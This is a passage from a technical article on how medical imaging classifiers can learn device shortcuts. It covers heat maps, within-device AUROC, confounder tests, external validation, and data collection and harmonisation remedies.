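The score is the logarithm of the odds of disease. If a scanner's noise adds 1 to every cell, the score rises by 1 and the odds multiply by 2.7, which turns a probability of 40% into 64%. The brightest cell is still the brightest because all the cells have risen equally. If all the values are positive and the software stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest, it draws the same map. Real noise would be less uniform, but the map could still centre on the lungs even when the scanner's noise determined the diagnosis. *Mask of Truth* warns that SHAP, another explanation method, might similarly miss noise specific to a scanner. The same doubt applies to the bright optic disc in the retinal autism study.

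Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on models whose shortcuts they had planted. They used hand radiographs, knee radiographs and pictures of dogs, and linked one class in each dataset to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check which models used the shortcut, they added the signal to other images. They counted a model as defective if this moved more than 85% of those images into the linked class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

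When the researchers knew to look for the tag and used images containing it, heat maps of the defective models did highlight it. But heat maps of sound models often highlighted it too, which would cause false alarms. On images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign that a model was defective. None of the heat map methods reliably revealed the blur, the planted signal most like an acquisition trace.

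They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For defective models, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a heat map, whether or not participants knew about the possible shortcuts. The maps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. The median was 2 only among participants who both knew about the shortcuts and received a different kind of explanation, which measures a model's dependence on a named concept.

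Newer evidence comes from ordinary errors rather than planted shortcuts. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on NIH chest radiographs and examined 303,768 decisions by each on images from the NIH and from hospitals in California and Vietnam. On images that radiologists had marked, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the abnormality in 57.5% of cases for one network and 38.1% for the other, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

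The team then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and whether this distinguished correct findings from false alarms. For the better-localised network, this measure had an AUROC of 0.48 at the NIH, no better than chance, compared with 0.65 for the network's own confidence. Adding the map to a confidence-based check raised the AUROC by no more than 0.011 at any hospital. False alarms usually had maps as anatomically plausible as those of correct findings. No radiologists used the maps in the study, so it can't show how they would have responded to them.

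Heat maps are still useful for suggesting visible features that a network may rely on, such as the side markers in DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's COVID-19 radiographs. But the evidence that the networks' scores depended on those markers came from swapping them.

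## Testing a model across devices, matched patients and new hospitals

Researchers can test whether a model relies on differences between cameras by comparing patients photographed with the same camera. A model that recognises disease should still rank a diseased patient above a healthy one. This method leaves the images unaltered, which is useful because nobody can convert a photograph from one camera into exactly what another would have recorded.

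### Same-device and cross-device pairs

The AUROC counts pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, so anyone with the scores can sort those pairs by device. Suppose a model in the two-camera example has some real skill. Among patients photographed by the same camera, it ranks the diseased one higher in 70% of pairs. But it also gives every image from camera A a higher score than every image from camera B:

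| Camera of the diseased patient | Camera of the healthy patient | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 6,400 |
| B | A | 20 × 20 = 400 | 0 |
| A | A | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 1,120 |
| B | B | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 1,120 |
| All | All | 10,000 | 8,640 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.864. The model ranks 6,400 pairs correctly and 400 incorrectly because of the camera alone. Only the 3,200 pairs in which both images come from the same camera test whether it recognises disease, and its AUROC on those is 0.70.

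*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the general formula for two groups, with credit to earlier work by Kallus and Zhou. For any number of devices, it becomes

pooled AUROC = sum of (*d*'s share of the diseased) × (*e*'s share of the healthy) × AUROC(*d*, *e*)

where the sum runs over every combination of devices *d* and *e*, and AUROC(*d*, *e*) compares diseased patients from *d* with healthy patients from *e*. The shares belong to the dataset, not to the model. The pooled figure therefore changes with the mix of patients, even if the model performs exactly as before on each camera:

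| Camera A's share of the diseased and of the healthy | AUROC within each camera | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.70 | 0.864 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.70 | 0.264 |

In the middle row, the pooled figure is too low because half of the pairs contain one image from each camera, and the model ranks only half of those correctly.

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, describe the same effect in real data and call it the AUC paradox. Their study, which a company funded, tested breast cancer models on 11,593 US screening exams, 102 of them with cancer, and 1,880 UK exams from a collection enriched with cancers, 590 of them with cancer. They trained three models, changing the training data each time to weaken a link they had found:

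| Training data | Pooled AUROC | US exams | UK exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exams | 0.945 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| Equal sampling from both countries | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.918 |
| Equal sampling, screening exams only | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

The pooled AUROC fell with each change while the AUROC in each country rose, although the US confidence intervals overlap. A developer who chose a model by its pooled AUROC would have picked the one that did worst in both countries.

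This is because about 77% of the pooled pairs compare a UK patient with cancer to a US patient without it, and only 22% compare patients from the same country. The published figures imply that the original model ranked about 98% of the first group correctly, but only about 61% of the few pairs in which the US patient had cancer and the UK patient didn't. Equal sampling narrowed this gap from 36.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The gap can't be attributed to scanners alone, because the two collections also differed in their patients and in how they were assembled.

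Sorting pairs of patients, one with cancer and one healthy, by the scanner each came from can reveal a problem that does not show up in the pooled or within-device figures. In the US data, the third model had an AUROC of 0.925 on an older scanner, 0.860 on a newer one and an unremarkable 0.882 on both together. Yet it did better when the patient with cancer came from the newer scanner and the healthy one from the older scanner than when the scanners were swapped, by 0.083 in the US and 0.102 in the UK. Cancer was more common among exams from the newer scanner in both countries, so a shortcut would be expected to produce a difference in this direction.

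Whether the pooled or the within-device AUROC is more useful depends on how a hospital will use the scores. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) notes that an average of within-group AUROCs suits ranking patients within each group, while the pooled AUROC suits ranking all patients together by one score. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) adds that a model can rank patients well within every group but still rank them badly across groups.

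In the two-camera example, the camera shifts the model's scores so much that any threshold separating sick from healthy patients on camera A will flag nobody on camera B, even though the AUROC within camera B is also 0.70. The within-device AUROC measures how well the model separates sick from healthy patients on the same device, but it doesn't show whether the device shifts the scores. Comparing sensitivity and specificity on each device, at the threshold the hospital will use, does show this.

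### Holding the device constant

The price of a within-device AUROC is precision. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) uses an upper limit on the variance of an AUROC, which holds for any continuous distribution of scores if the images are independent:

variance ≤ *A*(1 − *A*) / (the smaller of the number of diseased and the number of healthy)

Here *A* is the AUROC. For an *A* of 0.70 and 100 patients in each group, the standard error is at most 0.046. Camera A photographed only 20 healthy patients, so the limit for that camera is 0.102. Averaging the results from the two cameras lowers the limit to 0.072. The rarer combination of device and diagnosis limits the precision, however many patients the other combinations contain. In Tsue and colleagues' US test set, the older scanner had 3,994 exams without cancer but only 14 with it, and the 95% confidence interval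 for the original model ran from 0.816 to 0.982.

Readers often can't check for themselves how a model's performance differs between patient groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* collected 22 studies that reported performance by patient group, and only nine gave the numbers needed for a comparison.

Unlike separating the devices, matching can also hold constant the patients' age, sex and other recorded details. In the two-camera dataset, matching on the camera alone would pair camera A's 20 healthy patients with 20 of its diseased ones, and camera B's 20 diseased patients with 20 of its healthy ones, leaving 80 of the 200 patients. Each additional variable makes matches harder to find.

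The analysis then has to keep each patient matched with their partner. If the researcher compares each diseased patient only with their partner, the example model's expected AUROC is 0.70. If the researcher instead pools all 80 patients and calculates one AUROC, half of the comparisons are again between cameras and the expected AUROC drops to 0.60. The AUROC of 0.52 on matched patients in Badgeley and colleagues' hip fracture study might therefore understate what the model could do on a single scanner.

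Rebalancing the test set removes the link between device and diagnosis without pairing individual patients. One method discards patients at random until each camera has equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, which again leaves 80. Another keeps everyone and gives more weight to the rare combinations. Each healthy patient from camera A would count 2.5 times and each healthy patient from camera B 0.625 times, with the weights swapped for diseased patients. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 100 patients in each diagnostic group are then equivalent to about 64 equally weighted patients, compared with the 40 per group that remain after discarding.

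None of these methods can rescue a dataset with worst-case confounding, because it contains no within-device pairs.

### Varying the link between machine and disease

The photoacoustic study by Bender and colleagues is a good model for this kind of experiment because they varied the link in both training and testing. They examined four units of one product, the MSOT Acuity Echo. Three of the units, measured in a water tank, differed in sensor noise, laser energy and the signal from the probe's membrane. The patient images came from two units. One had broken sensors and ring-shaped noise, and in the other every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

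The team corrected the early sensors, suppressed the rings, averaged repeated frames, filled in the broken sensors from their neighbours and aligned the depth of the skin. The images' statistical dependence on the machine, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 0.440 to 0.189. Their dependence on the disease hardly changed (0.045 before and 0.043 after) and was still weaker than their dependence on the machine. A network could still identify the machine perfectly, and networks given only a 3-millimetre-wide patch of tissue reached an AUROC of 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

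For the disease models, the researchers built nine training sets with phi coefficients from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Each set contained 96 people, half with the disease and half from each of the two machines, so that only the pairing of machine and disease differed between sets. They trained five networks at each phi level and averaged their scores. They tested every model on the same 64 patients, 16 for each combination of machine and disease status.

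A balanced test set like this can stand in for a population with any link between machine and disease. If φ is positive when machine 1 images more of the diseased, then

sensitivity at φ = (1 + φ)/2 × sensitivity on machine 1 + (1 − φ)/2 × sensitivity on machine 2

Suppose a model detects 90% of the diseased patients on machine 1 and 50% on machine 2. Its sensitivity would be 82% in a hospital where φ is 0.6 and 58% where φ is −0.6. The formula for specificity is the same with the signs reversed, and the team derived a similar one for the AUROC. Developers can use this method for any pair of devices if the test set has enough patients in all four combinations of device and disease status.

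Models trained on data with no link between machine and disease kept a stable AUROC and performed similarly on both machines. When the training data contained such a link, the AUROC depended on the link in the test data. The stronger the link in training, the more sensitivity and specificity differed between machines. At the extreme, both differences reached 100 percentage points because the model classified everyone imaged on one machine as diseased and everyone imaged on the other as healthy.

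The heat maps also shifted as the link grew stronger. They centred on the tissue in models trained without a link, then moved towards the area above the skin and an arc of machine noise. They could reveal that a model was using the fingerprint because part of it lay where no disease could be, whereas JPEG texture on a mole covers the lesion itself.

Photoacoustic imaging differs from photography and radiography, and its ring noise and laser profiles have no direct equivalent in a photograph of a mole. The link strength at which bias appeared, 0.25, shouldn't be assumed to apply to other datasets either. The training sets were tiny, the machine was easy to recognise and the disease was hard to diagnose. Bender and colleagues expect that with fainter device fingerprints or easier diagnoses, it would take a stronger link to cause bias. With 16 people in each group, one patient changes a sensitivity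 by about 6 percentage points, so the test could also have missed small differences.

The causal result should apply more widely. Every training set had the same machines and corrections, and how far the models relied on the machine depended only on how machines were paired with disease. In models trained without a link between machine and disease, the early layers still contained clear information about the machine, but it had little apparent effect on the diagnosis. A second type of network gave consistent results.

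### Statistical tests of reliance

Developers who can't retrain a model at nine levels of confounding can still test its scores. A plain correlation between score and device won't do, because even a model that recognised only the disease would score camera A's patients higher on average. Several tests try to allow for this:

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a small P value suggests | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
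| Partial confounder test | Among patients with the same diagnosis, scores are independent of the device | The scores depend on the device beyond its link with the diagnosis | None |
| Full confounder test | Among patients from the same device, scores are independent of the diagnosis | The model is not driven by the device alone | None |
| Restricted permutation | The model has learned nothing about the diagnosis except through the device | The model has learned something more | For every shuffle |
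| Shortcut testing | How strongly models encode an attribute is unrelated to how unequal their errors are | Reliance on the attribute contributes to the unequal errors | A whole family of models |

A small P value in the partial confounder test is evidence that the confounder influences the model's predictions, while in the full confounder test it is evidence that the confounder does not entirely explain them. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a study of brain images from the UK Biobank, used both tests because a model influenced by a confounder can still have learned something about its target.

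Spisak (2022) proposed both confounder tests in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*. The partial test keeps the model's scores and the diagnoses fixed and shuffles the device labels while preserving the link between device and diagnosis. With a few devices and a yes-or-no diagnosis, this is close to shuffling the labels separately within the diseased and healthy groups. The P value is the share of shuffles in which device and score are at least as closely related as in the real data. The test needs a recorded device for each patient and a reasonable statistical model of how device depends on diagnosis. It makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores, though it produced too many false positives in simulations with extremely skewed data.

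Spisak applied the test to brain scans of 866 people from many imaging centres, 402 of them autistic. A model predicted autism with an AUROC of 0.71. The imaging centre explained only 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis but 16.9% of the variation in the model's scores, and the test rejected independence (P < 0.0001). After adjustment with ComBat, a method for removing differences between sites, the AUROC rose to 0.75, but the test still found bias from the centre (P = 0.009).

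A large P value is weak evidence against confounding if the test set is small. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 patients, the test detected confounding at least 94% of the time when the confounder explained about 4% of the variation in the scores. With 100 patients, the confounder had to explain about 12% of the variation for the test to detect it in 75% to 98% of simulations.

A small P value doesn't prove a shortcut either. If a hospital sends its sickest pneumonia patients to the portable machine, a model that uses only the lungs will score them higher than other pneumonia patients. Scores will then differ between machines even among patients with the same diagnosis. Where severity has been recorded, using it instead of a yes-or-no label would help.

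Restricted permutation shuffles the diagnoses within each device instead of shuffling the devices. In the two-camera dataset, the researcher randomly reassigns camera A's 80 diseased and 20 healthy labels among its patients, then does the same for camera B. A model trained on these labels can still learn to predict them from the camera and should score about 0.80. A model trained on the real diagnoses has to beat the scores from many such shuffles before it can count as having learned the disease.

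In a simulation from *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018), a model with no disease signal to learn reached an AUROC of about 0.75, well inside the range of the shuffled results (P = 0.59). In another simulation, with a stronger confounder and a real disease signal, the shuffled results centred near 0.9 and the model reached about 0.98, far outside their range.

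The method requires a recorded, categorical confounder, so continuous variables such as age have to be divided into groups. With too few groups, the method misses some of the confounding. In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) found that it missed a fair amount of age's influence when they split age into two groups.

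Their data came from phone sensors that recorded how people with and without Parkinson's disease walked. The classifiers scored above 0.81, but the shuffled results, which preserved the links with age and sex, centred near 0.7. The researchers used the difference to estimate an AUROC of about 0.66 without confounding. When they matched the participants, the shuffled results centred on 0.5, as they should, but spread much more widely because fewer people remained.

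The estimate of 0.66 may be biased. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, found that the average of the shuffled results is a biased measure of the confounder's contribution whenever the disease itself affects the data. After the shuffle, 80% of the "diseased" labels belong to camera A's patients, 80% of whom have the disease, and 20% belong to camera B's patients, 20% of whom have it. So 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the patients labelled diseased still have the disease. Even if neither camera left any trace in its images, a model that recognised the disease perfectly would score 0.68 against the shuffled labels, and a researcher might wrongly blame the cameras.

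The 2019 paper recommends directly checking whether scores, diagnosis and confounder show the independence expected of a well-adjusted model, which is close to Spisak's approach. Spisak also objects that the permutation method can produce too many false positives. The permutation method is still useful for testing whether a model has learned anything beyond the device, but not for dividing an AUROC into a medical share and a device share.

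Shortcut testing, from *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022), involves changing how strongly a network encodes an attribute and checking whether its errors change too. The researchers gave each network two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. They adjusted how the age output influenced training to make the shared part of the network encode age more strongly or more weakly. They trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings, and measured how accurately each network's internal features predicted age and how much its sensitivity and specificity varied with age.

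On NIH chest radiographs with fluid around the lungs, networks that encoded age more strongly tended to have slightly more unequal errors (rank correlation 0.22, ignoring the sign, P = 0.016). When the researchers dropped some patients so that those with fluid were on average 11.2 years older than those without, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the two groups by age, they found no significant relationship (P = 0.22).

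Measuring only how strongly a network encoded age would have been misleading about whether that encoding affected its errors. Among networks that could predict age about equally well, error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life in those trained on balanced data and 47% in those trained on the biased data. In the data for a skin-disease model, acne patients were 18.6 years younger than the others. The model encoded age strongly and its errors varied with age, but the test found no significant evidence that the encoding caused this variation (P = 0.07).

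Brown and colleagues tested age and race, not devices. A developer could replace the age output with one for the scanner and compare errors between scanners, but judging how well this works would require published results of that kind. The method is valid only if the training adjustment changes the encoding over a wide range and each subgroup is large enough to measure its errors. It also tests a way of training rather than one finished model, and a significant result doesn't measure the size of the shortcut's effect.

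### Testing at another hospital

External validation changes the devices, the patients and the staff's habits at once. Its big advantage over the other tests is that nobody has to name the confound in advance. The example model's AUROC falls from 0.864 to its real level of 0.70 if the new hospital photographs everyone with one camera, and to 0.60 if it uses both cameras equally for sick and healthy patients.

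If the new hospital also reserves camera A for patients its doctors are worried about, the AUROC stays at 0.864 and the test fails to detect the shortcut. The same can happen with a different camera model if it leaves a similar trace in the images, such as noise.

Pooling several hospitals in an external test can also inflate the result. Tsue and colleagues warn that the trials used to approve medical devices may rely on a combined AUROC. If one hospital contributes most of the diseased patients and its scanner raises the model's scores, the combined AUROC will be too high, even if the model was never trained on images from any of the hospitals.

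When the AUROC does fall, the cause may be the device or a different mix of cases. Suppose half of the diseased patients at the first hospital have obvious signs, for which the model's AUROC is 0.95, and half have subtle ones, for which it is 0.70. The overall AUROC is 0.825. At a hospital where only a tenth of the cases are obvious, it would be 0.725 even with identical machines. Differences in labelling can also lower the AUROC. If the new hospital counts suspected cases as positive, some of its positive patients will have no signs of disease for the model to detect.

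A study of mammograms illustrates how hard it is to separate these causes, although it aimed to improve a model rather than to validate one externally. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a Canadian screening programme, where suspicious exams are rare. They then added abnormal cases from a Chinese collection and from an American collection of digitised film. All the normal exams still came from Canada, so every image from outside Canada in the enlarged training set was abnormal.

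The AUROC on the Canadian test images fell from 0.737 to 0.644 when the Chinese cases were added, to 0.640 with the American ones and to 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity fell from 66% to 53–55%. With a new final layer, the same frozen network identified which collection an image came from with an AUROC of 0.9998, although all the images had been processed identically. The researchers conclude that the added cases pushed the classifier towards recognising the source instead of the disease.

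One of their results is hard to reconcile with this. They also tested the classifiers on sets that included foreign abnormal cases alongside Canadian normal ones. The AUROCs were only 0.648 to 0.653, although a classifier that had learned to treat foreign images as abnormal should have done very well. Unless foreign cases made up a small part of those test sets, recognition of the source can't be the whole explanation. The added cases also came from patients with biopsy results and often had clearly visible lesions, whereas the Canadian label meant only that an exam looked suspicious. The size of the drop is uncertain because the Canadian test set contained only about 30 suspicious exams and the analysis treated the four views of each exam as independent.

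Further comparisons at the new hospital can narrow down the cause of a drop in AUROC. If the AUROC within each device is close to the original within-device figure and only the pooled AUROC has fallen, the likely cause is the mix of devices and diagnoses. If the AUROC has fallen on every device, it helps to compare the original model with one trained on the new hospital's own images. If the new model does no better, harder cases or noisier labels are a more plausible explanation than a shortcut. If it does much better, the original model relied on something that did not transfer, which could be a shortcut or a real sign of disease that the new machines render differently. Imaging the same patients on a second device, or having one group of doctors label cases from both hospitals, would help to distinguish these explanations.

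## Collecting, processing and reporting images so that the device does not predict the diagnosis

Recognising the camera does little to help a model predict the diagnosis if the proportion of patients who are sick is the same for every camera. Developers can arrange this balance when they collect images or, less completely, when they select from existing ones. Otherwise they have to erase the camera's traces or train the network to ignore them. Balancing is more trustworthy than erasing traces because anyone can check the balance by counting patients, but developers can't confirm that every trace is gone without a complete list of them, which nobody can make.

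### Planning the collection

The safest time to photograph a patient is before anyone knows the diagnosis. A skin clinic could enrol everyone referred with a suspicious mole, photograph them all by the same routine, and only then take the biopsies. The biopsy result can't influence the photograph, but the doctor's suspicion still can, so the clinic has to assign cameras by a rule, such as a coin toss. Alternating cameras by weekday may still link the camera to the diagnosis if the specialist sees the most worrying cases on Tuesdays.

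Choosing each patient's camera by coin toss can still leave camera and diagnosis correlated in a small study. With *N* patients, the phi coefficient between the two varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*. With 60 patients, half of them diseased, about one study in 20 will have a phi of at least 0.25 in either direction, the level at which Bender and colleagues saw bias in photoacoustic images. With 200 patients, this would almost never happen. Photographing every patient with both cameras makes phi exactly zero and also produces the paired images needed to test the finished model.

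Imaging patients and healthy volunteers in mixed order prevents a software update or an ageing sensor from affecting one group more than the other. The same export program should save all the files. In *In the Picture*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) observe that dataset builders often define data collection poorly, while clinical trials follow stricter protocols, and suggest structured pilot studies to settle how images will be acquired. A pilot could reveal, for example, that the research nurse and the clinic export files with different programs.

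Patients who can't stand for a fixed X-ray unit have to be imaged in bed on a portable machine. Their controls should be patients who were also imaged in bed on that machine, for similar reasons, and turned out not to have the disease. These controls are sicker than the average healthy volunteer, so the model will probably score lower, but doctors on that ward need help telling these patients apart.

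Using one camera for everyone removes the link between device and diagnosis, but the model may then fail on other cameras. Imaging patients from both groups on each of several devices avoids this problem and allows accuracy to be reported separately for each device.

To prove directly that study design prevents this confounding, researchers would have to collect the same dataset twice, once with a link between device and diagnosis and once without. Bender and colleagues' photoacoustic experiment came close to this, and its models trained without a link kept a stable AUROC. Design can still fail when the disease affects how the image turns out, for example by making a child restless, so that the child moves during a retinal photograph.

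### Balancing the images that already exist

Developers who inherit a dataset can rebalance the training images in the same way as a test set, by discarding some or by weighting them all. The weight for a patient with diagnosis *y* from device *d* is

weight = P(*d*) × P(*y*) / P(*d*, *y*)

where P is a share of all the patients. In the two-camera dataset, a healthy patient from camera A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.5.

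Weighting becomes unreliable when a combination of camera and diagnosis is rare. If camera A had photographed 80 of 100 diseased patients but only one of 100 healthy ones, that healthy patient would get a weight of 40.5. A network could memorise this single picture and still treat camera A as a sign of disease in everyone else. A large network may also fit every training image, leaving hardly any error for the weights to magnify. Discarding images instead is safer if enough remain.

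Balancing usually lowers the score on an internal test set that still contains the link between device and diagnosis, because the model no longer benefits from the shortcut. Pooled AUROC fell for this reason in Tsue and colleagues' mammography study. A team that picks its final model by pooled AUROC will therefore tend to choose one that still relies on the shortcut.

Balancing also covers only the attributes someone has thought to balance. Those attributes must be balanced jointly, because camera and year together can predict the diagnosis even if neither does alone.

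Stratified splitting gives the training and test sets the same mix of patients, but it does not balance devices across diagnoses. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* stratified its data by manufacturer, exposure, sex, age and ethnicity, which makes the parts of a dataset comparable. If one manufacturer's machines took most of the images of sick patients, however, stratification reproduces that link between manufacturer and diagnosis in every part.

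### Devices that photographed only one group

Weighting the images cannot correct for a device that photographed only sick patients or only healthy ones. Suppose the disease adds *d* to the average redness of a picture, and using camera A instead of camera B adds *c*. If camera A took all the pictures of diseased patients and camera B took all the others, the two groups differ by *d* + *c*. A measured difference of 10 could come entirely from the disease, entirely from the camera, or from any combination of effects that adds up to 10. More patients would make the measured difference more precise, but neither more patients nor a better network could separate the two effects.

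Only new information can separate the two effects. Photographing some healthy people with camera A would give an estimate of *c*. A colour chart would help too, though it doesn't reflect light quite as skin does.

If the developer cannot collect new images, they should exclude images from devices that imaged only sick or only healthy patients from both training and testing. The loss is smaller than it seems, because those devices provide no sick and healthy patients to compare on the same device. Including their images can even do harm, as the foreign mammograms did in Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues' Canadian study. If every device imaged only one group, no usable images remain, and the developer should not report an accuracy figure for diagnosis.

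### Converting every file the same way

Processing can weaken the device traces that a network could use to predict the diagnosis, but the link between device and diagnosis remains in the dataset. Developers should start from the earliest version of each file they can get and convert all the files with one program, using the same settings and the same order of steps.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free program for this kind of preparation. Its makers built and tested it with 21,862 radiographs from 39 centres in seven countries. The program applies look-up tables, which translate stored pixel values into the shades a viewer should display. Afterwards the radiographs varied less in intensity, and the differences between manufacturers shrank on every measure the team used. But a network may still be able to identify the manufacturer even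 when the average differences are smaller. Dack and Dai's networks recognised the source dataset almost perfectly after similar standardisation.

AutoQC also finds printed text and markers and replaces them with plausible surroundings. In tests, it removed all the annotations from 88.5% of radiographs, only some from 2.3% and none from 0.4%. The other 8.9% had none to remove. In about 0.5%, it wrongly painted over part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing. These failure rates are low, but failures may cluster, since the program could fail every time on one hospital's unusual labels. Counting the failures by diagnosis would show whether they cluster.

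The team tested the benefit of removing text on networks that recognise whether a radiograph is a frontal view. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the text was removed, so it had partly relied on the text. Networks trained on images without text did well whether the text in the test images had been painted out or covered with black boxes. The experiment would be worth repeating with a disease instead of the view.

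The program's quality check is much weaker. It flagged only 34.0% of poor-quality radiographs, though it passed 96.7% of the good ones. It mostly missed scratches and missing pixels, which were especially common in one public collection of COVID-19 radiographs. Without those images, it flagged every poor one. But combining that collection with healthy controls from elsewhere would associate scratches with COVID-19, and the check would miss most of the scratches. The program's makers acknowledge that its own networks may be confounded too, and want radiologists to stay involved. AutoQC takes about 17 seconds per image on 100 processors and a graphics card, or nearly three weeks for 100,000 images.

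### Random compression

Saving each training image at a random JPEG quality keeps the quality of the most recent save from correlating with the diagnosis. Ehrlich and colleagues tested this kind of training on everyday photographs. They compressed each picture at a random quality between 10 and 90, before any cropping or resizing, and fine-tuned existing networks on the results. This recovered much of the accuracy the networks otherwise lost on compressed pictures, but lowered their accuracy on uncompressed ones.

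Their experiment treated every category alike, so it concerns robustness rather than shortcuts. In a confounded dataset, random compression may also fail to hide the original compression differences, because an image first saved coarsely keeps traces of that compression when it is saved again, as the double-compression example showed. Mild random compression may leave those differences detectable, while strong compression may remove faint signs of disease. Even moderate compression made the scaphoid model miss more fractures, although its training had not included compressed images. Developers can look for a workable range of settings by training a model on each of several ranges and repeating the re-saving test on each model.

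Repairing the compression looks like an attractive alternative, but it can backfire. Ehrlich and colleagues trained a second network to restore compressed pictures before they reach the classifier. It learned to minimise

| classifier's output for the original − classifier's output for the compressed and repaired copy |

If the classifier already relies on traces of the camera in the original, this goal rewards the repair network for preserving them. Ehrlich and colleagues also point out that software can recognise uncompressed files by their extension and skip the repair. That makes sense for photographs in general, but in a medical dataset where one group's files are JPEGs and the other's are PNGs, it would repair only one group, adding a new difference between them. In the colorectal tissue dataset, it would skip every patch, because the TIFF extension hides the earlier compression.

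### Harmonising colour and intensity

Harmonisation shifts or rescales the images from each device so that all devices agree on average. The correction can create a device difference if the devices saw different mixtures of patients. Suppose that in the two-camera dataset the disease adds 10 to a measured feature and the cameras have no effect at all:

| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient, before | 0 | 0 |
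| Diseased patient, before | 10 | 10 |
| Average, before | 8 | 2 |
| Shift towards the common average of 5 | −3 | +3 |
| Healthy patient, after | −3 | 3 |
| Diseased patient, after | 7 | 13 |

Before the correction, the two cameras gave the same readings for patients in the same condition, but afterwards camera B reads 6 higher than camera A. The developer can avoid this by estimating the shift between cameras from comparable people, such as healthy volunteers photographed with each camera, or from a colour chart. Some methods, such as ComBat, can account for the diagnosis when they estimate the shift. In that case, the estimate should come only from the training patients, or the test patients' diagnoses will leak into their images.

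Correcting for acquisition differences can help, and it reduced underdiagnosis in Lotter's study of chest radiographs, but it rarely removes all trace of the device. The imaging centre still influenced Spisak's autism predictions after correction with ComBat, and a network could still identify the machine after Bender and colleagues' corrections.

### Training a network to discard the device

Adversarial training attempts to remove device information from the network's internal features. The network gets two outputs, one that predicts the disease and one that predicts the device. The device output learns to name the device as well as it can. The shared part of the network, which computes the features, meanwhile learns to minimise

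disease error − λ × device error

so it improves its own score by making the device hard to name. The number λ sets how much accuracy on the disease the developer will give up for this.

The method can delete signs of disease when disease and device are correlated. If it succeeds completely on the two-camera dataset, the model's answers carry no information about the camera, so the model must flag the same share of patients on both cameras. A perfect model would flag 80% of camera A's patients and 20% of camera B's, so this model must make mistakes. If it flags 50% on each, it misses at least 30 of camera A's diseased patients and wrongly flags at least 30 of camera B's healthy ones. Its accuracy on this dataset can't exceed 70%, even if the disease is obvious in every picture.

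A weaker requirement avoids this limit. The device output can be trained to identify the camera separately among the diseased and among the healthy, so that the features lose only the camera information that the diagnosis doesn't explain. A perfect diagnosis would meet this requirement. But if sicker patients go to the portable machine, severity still differs between machines within the diseased group, and the training may remove signs of severity. If one camera imaged all the diseased and another all the healthy, the device output has nothing to distinguish within either group, so the method has no effect.

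Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing, which used an adjustment of this kind, suggests when such training might help. When the data linked age to the disease, models that encoded age less strongly had more equal errors. This association was not significant once the researchers had balanced the groups by age. Removing an attribute may therefore help when the data link it to the disease, but may add little after balancing. The same may not hold for scanners, which a network can recognise far more easily than age.

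A developer can also choose a different dataset for pretraining. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that medical models are more sensitive to shortcuts if they are pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday pictures, than on RadImageNet, a collection of about a million radiological images. Another approach, from the 2025 study of knowledge distillation that imitated scanners with added noise, uses a teacher network to guide the inner layers of a second network. The teacher has to learn from data in which the confound is absent or weak, so the developer still has to collect some images properly.

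### Repeating the tests

After applying any of these remedies, a developer should repeat the same tests, including the comparison of patients from the same device and, where possible, the test with altered images. Failure to recognise the device from the network's features is weak evidence by itself that the remedy worked, because the device classifier used in adversarial training may have been poor, and a larger one trained afterwards may succeed. Recognising the device is just as inconclusive, because a network can retain device information without using it for the diagnosis.

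The FDA's draft guidance recommends processing test data only in ways that represent what the model will receive in use. If a developer removes text from test radiographs by hand but the hospital's system will not, the test does not measure how the model will perform in that hospital. Developers can balance a test set to detect a shortcut, but they also have to measure sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold on patients in their natural proportions.

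### What to disclose

A list of the cameras in a study is not enough to judge it. In the two-camera dataset, each camera photographed exactly half of the patients, so a paper could truthfully report a balanced mix of devices. The link appears only when the table divides each camera's patients by diagnosis. For the model from the previous section, which has some real skill but also scores camera A higher, a useful disclosure might look like this, with invented details:

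| | Camera A | Camera B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy patients | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Dates | 2022–2023 | 2022–2023 | 2022–2023 |
| Original files | JPEG, coarse quantization table | JPEG, fine quantization table | |
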